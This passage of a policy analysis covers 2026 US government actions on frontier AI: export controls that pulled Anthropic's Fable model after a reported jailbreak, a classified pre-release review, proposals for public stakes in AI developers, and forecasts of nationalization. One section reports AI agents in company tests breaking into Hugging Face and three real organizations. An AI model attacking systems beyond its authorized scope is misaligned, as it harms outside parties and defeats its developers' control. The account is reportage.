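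The letter didn't describe the technical problem. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that made the model capable of producing a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused.

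In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

If Anthropic described the demonstration accurately, its argument about other models is strong, because recalling Fable while leaving GPT-5.5 on sale would have protected nobody. The government could reply that Fable was built on a more powerful model, so even a small flaw in its safeguards might lead to something worse. Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge who was right. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call"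 and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't tell on short notice which users were foreign. Lutnick's letter did not forbid the company from serving Americans, and export-control law gives him no obvious power to do that.

An internet address can show a user's location but not her citizenship. Determining citizenship was even harder for business customers, since one company account may serve hundreds of employees and pass the model's answers on to thousands of outside customers. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of all of them. Guessing was risky because export law can impose civil penalties on a company even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules.

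Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable. It sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the act. It dropped the case after access returned, according to a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane (2026), so no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export.

A similar order might affect fewer Americans if developers had already checked their customers' citizenship, because they could comply and still serve American customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such checks would be expensive, and many users would dislike showing a passport to a chatbot company. Until developers introduce them, Commerce can use its power over foreigners'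 access to take a model off the American market.

### What Anthropic agreed to before the lifting

Anthropic did not sue. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but Fable remained unavailable.

The second letter also says that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but Lutnick did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had added safeguards to address the problem Amazon's researchers had found, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. So Commerce had made Anthropic restrict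 what its model would do, four months after the Pentagon tried to make it remove restrictions.

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models on sale had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested those models against the same standard, and whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler told a House committee in July that Commerce's own letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

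Anthropic would have had a good argument in court that access is not an export, because the bureau had itself said so three times. But it would have had to show that Commerce had clearly broken the law, rather than stretched it, and it would have lost sales while it waited for a ruling. Even in *Youngstown*, an unusually fast case, the final ruling took longer than Anthropic's negotiations.

### Executive Order 14409

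Ten days before the letter, President Trump had set up a gentler way to review models. He had planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On June 2 he signed a scaled-back version, which deals with models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order calls these "covered frontier models".

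The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
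2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with anyone else.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although some summaries describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the trusted-partner stage can last, so a model could reach the public much more than a month after the government first receives it.

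The order also says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for new models. But a later section preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, which include Commerce's export controls. Lutnick's letter ten days later therefore did not violate the order, though it went against the order's spirit.

The NSA is in charge of the review. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects it to work as a classified intelligence function, because the decision belongs to an intelligence chief rather than a civilian agency that writes public rules. Biden's 2023 order imposed a legal duty to report, with a published threshold that any company could check for itself. Trump's process is voluntary, but a developer can't work out on its own whether a model is covered.

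### What officials have not published

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. The White House said in early August that it had met the deadline, and on August 4 officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that officials had no plans to release it. The tests and thresholds are classified, but according to The Next Web, the framework itself isn't.

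Part of the framework's scope has leaked. People who briefed reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, whose weights anyone can download. They also said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

Excluding open models from the review is odd on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The exclusion also lets a developer avoid review of a dangerous model by publishing its weights. Officials may have excluded open models because they thought such models were usually less capable, or because they wanted to help American open models compete with Chinese ones. Export law has a similar gap, because the regulations generally exempt published software.

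Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting accepted the arrangement, while smaller developers complained that they couldn't see the rules. The list of trusted partners is also secret, although companies on it get weeks of access to a tool their competitors don't have. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy announced a lawsuit on September 2 to enforce its request for information about the framework.

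The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release and had examined Fable.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model went through a version of this process before the framework existed. On June 26, the day Commerce partly relented on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it had previewed GPT-5.6 to the government. At the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told officials who they were. OpenAI called the limit a "short-term step" and said it expected a broader release in the coming weeks. The restricted stage lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

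No law required OpenAI to wait, and no official is known to have threatened it. But people at OpenAI knew that Anthropic's best public model had been offline for two weeks after Anthropic, by Sacks's account, refused a similar request. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported three days later that some people in the industry, which had relied heavily on Trump to regulate lightly, now wished for rules like Biden's.

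Critics saw favoritism because the government had sent OpenAI a request but Anthropic an order. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI could delay GPT-5.6 with little disruption because it was not yet on sale, while Fable already had customers and Anthropic thought the reported flaw was trivial.

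### The summer's break-ins and the security case

Some people who dislike this review still support some kind of review before release. De Mooy concedes that it is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. A model that can find unknown flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. If banks and utilities get it a few weeks before criminals and foreign spies do, they can repair their systems. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that a developer doesn't. A developer that has spent heavily on a model also has a financial reason to play down its problems.

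Two disclosures in July made the danger more concrete. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

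These incidents strengthen the case for government oversight in general, because neither company had intended its agents to attack anyone outside. They are weaker evidence for the controls the government actually had. The models did the damage during the companies' own tests, so a 30-day review of finished models would have come too late to prevent it. No foreign user was involved, so a license requirement for foreigners would not have applied. Rules on how developers isolate their agents during training and testing would have been more useful. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August officials were working with the companies in secret on safety measures of some kind, and that lawmakers were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

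The June order may have reduced security while it lasted. Security experts wrote in an open letter, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Commerce gave some weight to this concern, since the first users it readmitted were organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

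### The autumn agreements and Emil Michael's threat

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

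Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities adds to the duties the industry has taken on. The Cato Institute complains that it isn't clear which agency will judge whether companies keep these commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

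In an October interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael, the force's vice chair, threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, which made the commitments look less voluntary. Kessler had told Congress much the same in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's process.

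### Is this licensing in all but name?

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which is close to accurate for the largest closed developers. A developer can legally skip the review and release a finished model immediately, but Commerce could then send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Unless the company could separate its foreign users from its American ones, it would have to withdraw the model and lose all its revenue from it. Most developers will submit their models, whatever the executive order says about permits, because a month's delay is a smaller loss than the one they would risk by skipping the review.

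The system is worse for developers than a licensing law in one respect, because they have to wait for the government without getting any assurance in return. A license normally protects the company that obtains it. If a drug regulator approves a medicine, for example, the maker can sell it until the regulator finds a reason to withdraw approval and follows a set procedure. Anthropic let officials examine Fable before release and still lost it three days after launch.

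The review also differs from licensing in some ways. No company is known to have skipped it since August, so it is uncertain whether Commerce would punish one that did. The government has issued one such order and lifted it in less than three weeks. Another would anger American customers and drive foreign ones toward suppliers in other countries. It might also lead to the court ruling that the government has so far avoided. The framework doesn't cover developers of open models.

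Whether officials are jawboning depends on what they threaten and why. They may ask a company to delay a product, and may warn it that they will use their legal powers for the purpose Congress intended. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats of regulatory action to suppress speech they dislike. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the NRA. A developer could rely on it if officials threatened export controls because of a model's political opinions or the company's public statements. The developer would have a weaker case if officials objected to the model's hacking skills, because courts haven't settled whether releasing a model is speech.

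Michael's choice of words could cause the government trouble. The export rules that Lutnick used cover emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, not a failure to "cooperate". If Commerce restricted a developer soon after a quarrel with the White House, the company's lawyers would cite the interview as evidence that security was a pretext. Anthropic used Hegseth's posts in the same way to win its California case. The export act doesn't rule out constitutional claims, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it says that a company in this position can't turn to the courts. Cato is right, though, that a secret standard makes pretext much harder to prove, because a company can't show that officials treated it differently from its competitors if it doesn't know what they require of anyone.

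Critics of the executive order disagree about how to fix it. Heath objects to how much it leaves to the president's discretion, while Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the structure is sound and regrets that it isn't mandatory. Both could accept a statute that made review compulsory and limited what officials could do with it. Anthropic has asked for something similar. Two days before the June order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and the company said after the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's support is partly self-interested, because large developers can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones.

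The administration's best reason for secrecy is that adversaries would learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could tune a model to score just below it. De Mooy answers that for decades the government published simple export control limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies knew when the rules applied, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. For AI, officials could publish a rough measure of computing power or capability that triggers a review and keep the tests secret. Kessler gave little sign of wanting more formal rules. He told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

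For now, the government can influence when a closed model is released and who gets it first, and it has shown that it can take one off the market. Neither the export letters nor the framework gives officials any influence over what a developer trains next.

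## Proposals for public ownership of AI developers and Nvidia (June to December 2026)

A week before the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, President Trump told reporters that the American public might become part owner of the leading AI developers. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, had just called for the same thing on a much larger scale, and OpenAI had published its own proposal for public ownership in April. As far as is publicly known, no developer had given the government any shares by early December.

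### The four proposals

OpenAI's April policy paper proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in other companies that use AI. The government could pay the fund's returns to households, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). In early June, Sanders proposed that the government take half ownership of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

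On June 4, the news site NOTUS reported that officials were considering government stakes in AI companies. Trump confirmed this the next day, saying that "pieces could be given to the American public". When reporters asked about Sanders, Trump said his and Sanders's economic views weren't that far apart. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes Trump's interest partly to pressure from his own supporters, many of whom distrust AI companies. Trump was still promoting the idea on June 22, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026).

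CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year, and that OpenAI would donate the shares. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading developer give 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Mint reported that a government-run fund would hold the shares. The fund would resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

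| | OpenAI's paper (April) | Sanders (June) | Trump (June) | Altman (reported July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | No figure reported | 50% | Undecided | 5% of each leading developer |
| **How the government gets the shares** | A fund invests in companies | The government takes them | OpenAI donates them, according to CNBC | Companies contribute them |
| **Votes, if the shares are ordinary ones** | Depends on what the fund buys | 50% at most | Depends on the size | 5% at most |
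| **Who gets the money** | Possibly households | A public fund | Possibly households | The public, through a fund |
| **What Congress must do** | Create the fund and pay for it | Pass a law to obtain the shares | Approve payments to households | Approve payments to households |

The row on votes is an inference, because the press accounts give no voting terms for any of the proposals. The row on Congress follows from general law. Officials must normally deposit the money they receive in the Treasury, and they can't spend it without an appropriation from Congress. The president could perhaps find an agency with the power to accept donated shares, but he couldn't send households the proceeds on his own authority. The companies could avoid this problem by giving the shares to a private trust that paid people directly, but then the government wouldn't own the shares.

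Sanders's plan would need much more from Congress. If a law took half of OpenAI, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners for it. Congress could try to write the law as a tax that companies pay in new shares. The owners would probably argue that this was still a taking that required payment, or that it was a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

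A donation raises a different legal problem if officials demand it in return for something. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop as a condition of selling the rest. A developer could cite that case if officials demanded 5% of its shares before letting it release a model. That argument would be much harder to make if the developer had signed a document calling the shares a gift.

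### What 5% of OpenAI would buy

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a 5% stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion. That is more than CFR's October total for all government stakes and related deals. By late September, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $70 billion.

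Divided among the country's roughly 133 million households, $42.6 billion comes to about $320 each, and a fund meant to last couldn't pay all of it out. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, roughly the share Alaska draws from its fund, each household would receive about $16 a year. OpenAI doesn't pay regular dividends, so the fund would have to sell some shares each year to raise the money. Half of OpenAI would be worth $426 billion at the March valuation and would support a yearly payment of about $160 per household.

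A 5% holding would give the government almost no control. Shareholders typically vote on directors, mergers and changes to a company's charter, not on what a model may do or when to release it. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the whole board, so a government with 5% of the ordinary shares couldn't choose any directors.

Half the ordinary shares might not give the government control either. Under Anthropic's planned structure, a company for the founders would have 50.1% of the votes and a trust would appoint most of the board. If the remaining votes were divided in proportion to ordinary shares, half of those shares would carry about 25% of all votes. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg has shares with ten votes each. If Meta issued enough one-vote shares to give the government half of the company, a rough calculation suggests the government would have about a third of the votes and Zuckerberg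 about 40%.

To give the public control, a law would therefore have to change how these companies elect their boards or give the government a golden share like the one it holds in US Steel.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In November the government influenced Nvidia's choice of chief executive without owning any of the company. The board accepted the resignation of co-founder and chief executive Jensen Huang on November 11, according to company filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*. Huang had admitted being unfaithful to his wife. Press reports linked him to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denied.

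On November 17, Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him. In its announcement on November 23, Nvidia said the board was confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The company did not name the officials or describe their advice.

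On the day of Nvidia's board vote, Trump posted that he hoped the company would reinstate Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Afterwards he said that he had spoken to directors "directly and indirectly" and had "convinced them". He also said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. White House spokesman Steven Cheung said publicly that Trump was "totally involved".

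Anonymous sources told Semafor that Trump dialed into the board meeting, and an anonymous source told the Associated Press that Vice President JD Vance presented Trump's case to directors that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* states that Trump confirmed the call, but the Associated Press reported that he declined to say whether he had joined it.

The directors also had commercial reasons to change their minds. Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the day of the announcement, so investors badly wanted Huang back. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that influential people in Silicon Valley had lobbied Trump and Vance on Huang's behalf. Trump had an interest in claiming credit, and nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether the directors would have reversed their decision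 without him.

But the board did need an assurance about national security that only the government could provide, because without one, rehiring a man whom foreign spies might have targeted would have been a serious legal risk for the directors. Trump's administration gave that assurance while he was campaigning for Huang's return. Trump told CNBC that the government had done a "very thorough investigation", according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Only eleven days earlier, the attorney general had said that the Justice Department had not decided whether the woman was a spy. Senators from both parties asked which officials had advised the board and what they had said.

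### The reported threat to use the Defense Production Act

On November 25, The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to press Nvidia's board. Its three unnamed sources said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, took part in the discussions before Huang's return. One source, an administration official, said the government could make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects.

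A Pentagon official, also unnamed, told Cook that the conversations "never happened" and that Hegseth, Feinberg and Emil Michael had made no such proposal. Hegseth had publicly threatened Anthropic with the same law in February, which makes the report plausible but doesn't prove it.

Even if the discussions took place, they may not have affected the board. It is unclear whether anyone told Nvidia or whether the idea reached Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which retells the Post's report. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors did not see the discussions as a threat.

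The Defense Production Act (DPA) doesn't cover employment contracts, so it doesn't let the government choose a chief executive. The Pentagon would have had to order chips it claimed to need for national defense, and Nvidia could have argued in court that the real purpose was to punish its board. Bill Greenwalt, a DPA expert at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law did not support such a use, according to The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO*.

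The threat might still have worried Nvidia, even though the government would normally pay the usual price. A rated order doesn't bind the Taiwanese manufacturer that Nvidia mainly relies on, so Nvidia couldn't count on getting extra chips for the military and would have to take them from other customers, including the companies that train frontier models. Greenwalt thought restricting Nvidia's exports would give the government more leverage, which seems right because Commerce already decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

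### Talk of a government stake in Nvidia

On the day of Huang's return, CNBC asked Trump whether he had considered a government stake in Nvidia. Trump said he "would have loved it" but didn't want to get sued, and mentioned insider trading (Mancini, *Trump Says He 'Would Have Loved' an Nvidia Stake*). The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". On December 1, Semafor quoted unnamed senior White House officials as saying people should take those comments seriously.

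Officials had not raised the idea of a stake with Nvidia by then, and no details had emerged about its size or structure, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government would have trouble copying the Intel deal because it has given Nvidia no comparable grants to convert into shares, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that Nvidia didn't need financial support.

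Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so buying 9.9% of them would have cost close to $400 billion at the closing price on November 23. The government got the same percentage of Intel in exchange for less than $9 billion of support. Congress would have to fund a purchase on that scale, so a large stake is realistic only if Nvidia gives the shares away or sells them far below their market price.

Intel board materials unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit suggest how officials might ask a company for an ownership stake. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to the materials, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against thinking "that this is a negotiation". The materials also say he was advised that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration,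 including help with customers.

These materials give Intel's side of the conversations, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request. Still, the materials are much better evidence of jawboning than Trump's public remarks about the deal. They also raise the question of how voluntary it would be for AI developers to "donate" shares under the proposed plans. A developer that depends on the government for export licenses and early model reviews could give up 5% of its shares without being ordered to, and its directors might feel they had as little choice as Intel's did.

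### The "national champions" label

In mid-November, the administration was preparing to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to announce the list. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* attributes the list to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

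The program is meant to help American companies compete abroad with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. It would combine American chips, models and other products into packages that foreign governments and businesses could buy more easily. According to the Commerce Department's website, selected companies could receive faster decisions on export licenses, government support for their work abroad and access to federal financing.

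The reported terms don't include government shares or any say over how the companies train or release models, so the label would not amount to state control. But it could make developers more dependent on the government. A company that built its foreign sales on quick licenses and federal loans would have more to lose in a later dispute. The department that offers the quick licenses also took Anthropic's Fable model off the market in June. Anthropic is on the list even though the Pentagon was still treating it as a supply-chain risk.

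### The case for public ownership

If AI replaces much of human work, income will shift from workers to the companies' owners. Public shares would return some of that income to everyone, and would pay the most in scenarios where people most needed the money. Suppose the leading developers were one day worth $20 trillion together. A 5% stake would be worth $1 trillion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each household about $375 a year. That would help but would not replace a salary, so the argument supports a stake of Sanders's size much better than one of Altman's.

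Owning shares would let the public benefit from a rise in a company's value before it makes a profit. Opponents can reply that the government could instead raise its 21% tax on companies' taxable profits. A higher tax would be simpler, but it would raise little from a developer that spends nearly everything it earns on chips and data centers.

Supporters also want the public to have a say, since a few executives now make decisions that could affect millions of jobs. A passive 5% stake wouldn't provide that, so the government would need a stake with real voting power. If a cabinet secretary cast the votes, the president would gain a new way to control developers. Congress could give the votes to an independent board instead, but the Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress limit the president's power to fire board members.

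### The case against it

The conflict of interest would be greater with AI developers than with most companies, because the government reviews, buys and restricts their models. If it also owned shares, delaying the release of a dangerous model could reduce the value of the public's fund. Voters who received yearly payments might blame the officials who ordered the delay.

Trump's own investments create a second conflict of interest. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* reports that he held tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares while pressing for Huang's return, and that the White House denied any conflict over Huang. Even if outside managers run his investments, Trump presumably knew that he would gain if the shares rose.

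Public ownership could also protect the companies already ahead. Altman's version would treat the leading developers alike, which is fairer than a stake in OpenAI alone. But startups would have to compete with companies whose failure would cost every household money. Lenders might expect the government to rescue those companies, and so lend to them at lower interest rates. OpenAI has an interest in such an arrangement because giving up a 5% stake might win it political protection and weaken support for taking a 50% stake.

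Critics also expect weaker oversight, and events at Nvidia give some support for that. According to the Observer article, the safeguards Nvidia announced with Huang's return included a new compliance chief who would report to a board committee. A week later, Nvidia said the compliance chief would report to both the committee and Huang, and it put a new security chief and a new head of national security under Huang alone. Commerce put Megaspeed on its export blacklist only on the day Huang returned, although Bessent said four agencies had wanted it there for months.

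These events suggest that officials who badly want a company to succeed may be slow to police it, and a shareholding would give them another reason to want that success. They can't show that ownership itself weakens oversight, because the government owned no Nvidia shares. The Observer article proposes attaching conditions to every federal stake, such as a security officer who answers only to the board. Congress could impose the same conditions by law on companies in which the government owns no shares.

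Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that he expects them to investigate the existing stakes in 2027. They may be less united on what should replace those stakes. Sanders, who votes with them, wants the government to own far more of the AI industry than Trump has suggested, while other Democrats object mainly to the lack of safeguards in Trump's deals. Any fund that pays households would need Democratic votes.

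## How likely consolidation is: the competing forecasts

None of the public-ownership proposals of 2026 would merge one AI developer with another. Altman's plan would give the government 5% of each of several competing companies, and Sanders's would give it half of each. Forecasters have disagreed since 2024 about whether the government will go further and consolidate the developers.

### The case for a single government project

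In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of consolidation. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans). He expects Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

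He argues that if superintelligence could make existing arsenals obsolete, the government would not let a chief executive control it, just as it would not let one own nuclear weapons. He also doubts that a company could protect its weights once Chinese intelligence made stealing them a top priority. Protecting them would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centers, and only the government can provide some of these. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national project, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab already.

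Aschenbrenner also thinks competing developers would find it hard to slow down together. If tests of a new model gave ambiguous warnings just as spies reported that China had stolen the previous one, someone would have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He would rather a government chain of command made that decision, though he isn't confident it would be competent.

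He expects officials to start debating a project around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI hacks critical systems by itself or someone discovers Chinese spies in the labs. The project would be underway between late 2026 and 2028. It might not involve seizure. He suggests a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

He thinks governments react late and then all at once, so a few years with little government action wouldn't prove him wrong. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941.

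*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional leading developer, OpenBrain. The Pentagon starts contracting with it directly in late 2026. In February 2027 someone in the administration suggests nationalizing the company, but the president's advisers say that would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president only adds security requirements to its contract. By August, AI systems dominate AI research, and the White House prepares a plan in case the American lead shrinks. Under the plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the data centers of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%.

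The DPA doesn't authorize a president to hand one company's data centers to another, because its requisition power lapsed in 1953. A president would probably need a new law to do that.

### The case for control without ownership

The research group Convergence Analysis replied to Aschenbrenner in August 2024 with *Soft Nationalization*. The paper predicts that the government will tighten its control of frontier developers step by step as security fears grow, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

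One reason nationalization may be unlikely is the size of the companies. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and they had built their AI work into the rest of their businesses. Taking over only Google's AI lab would still disrupt the parent company's plans and provoke a huge legal fight. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition explains the country's lead in AI, so they would worry that nationalization would put that lead at risk.

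The main reason, though, is that officials can get most of what they want by easier means. Convergence Analysis lists thirteen kinds of measures, each with mild and severe versions. For example, the government could ask a developer to report its main customers, require approval for large contracts, or make a federal agency the only distributor of its models. To oversee research, it could station officials permanently inside a lab, as nuclear regulators do at power plants.

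The Cairo Review made a similar forecast in mid-2026 and expects a rough order. Officials first make sure they can see what developers are doing, then attach conditions to training and release, and then bring the developers into classified work with government priority. A formal takeover becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis occurs. Four things could speed this up:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold
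- a major training run that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The result would look much like the defense industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing describes a similar arrangement, but he also predicts the merger. The disagreement over consolidation is therefore narrower than the word "nationalization" suggests.

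### The case for several private developers

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, another reply to Aschenbrenner from mid-2024, accepts his forecasts about the technology but not his conclusion about the government. Tanks and missiles depend on electricity, but the government never took over the electricity industry to keep its methods secret. It buys electricity, steel and computers on the open market and guards only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of their supply chain. If a general AI model becomes a weapon only when the military adds secret data and tools, the government can buy the model and protect the rest.

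A reader objected that the added tools cost little, since a few engineers can build them in months, while the model is expensive and anyone who steals its weights gets it for free. This objection has become stronger since 2024. In June 2026, officials worried that Fable could produce a cyber weapon without any secret military equipment.

There are now better reasons to expect several developers rather than one. The Pentagon has said it doesn't want to rely on one supplier. The government can't order researchers to keep working, and it lacks enough computers of its own. In a letter on "strategic compute", OpenAI urged the government to secure computing power in advance, much as it stores oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The letter cites a May 2026 news report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. OpenAI would profit from such purchases, but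 the reported $9 billion suggests officials also saw a shortage.

### The forecasts against the record

These forecasts are specific enough to compare with events up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The labs merge and Congress spends trillions, starting between late 2026 and 2028 | Neither had happened, but the period has only begun |
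| Aschenbrenner | A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking on its own, alarms Washington | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The Pentagon starts contracting with the leading developer in late 2026 | It made agreements with four developers in mid-2025 |
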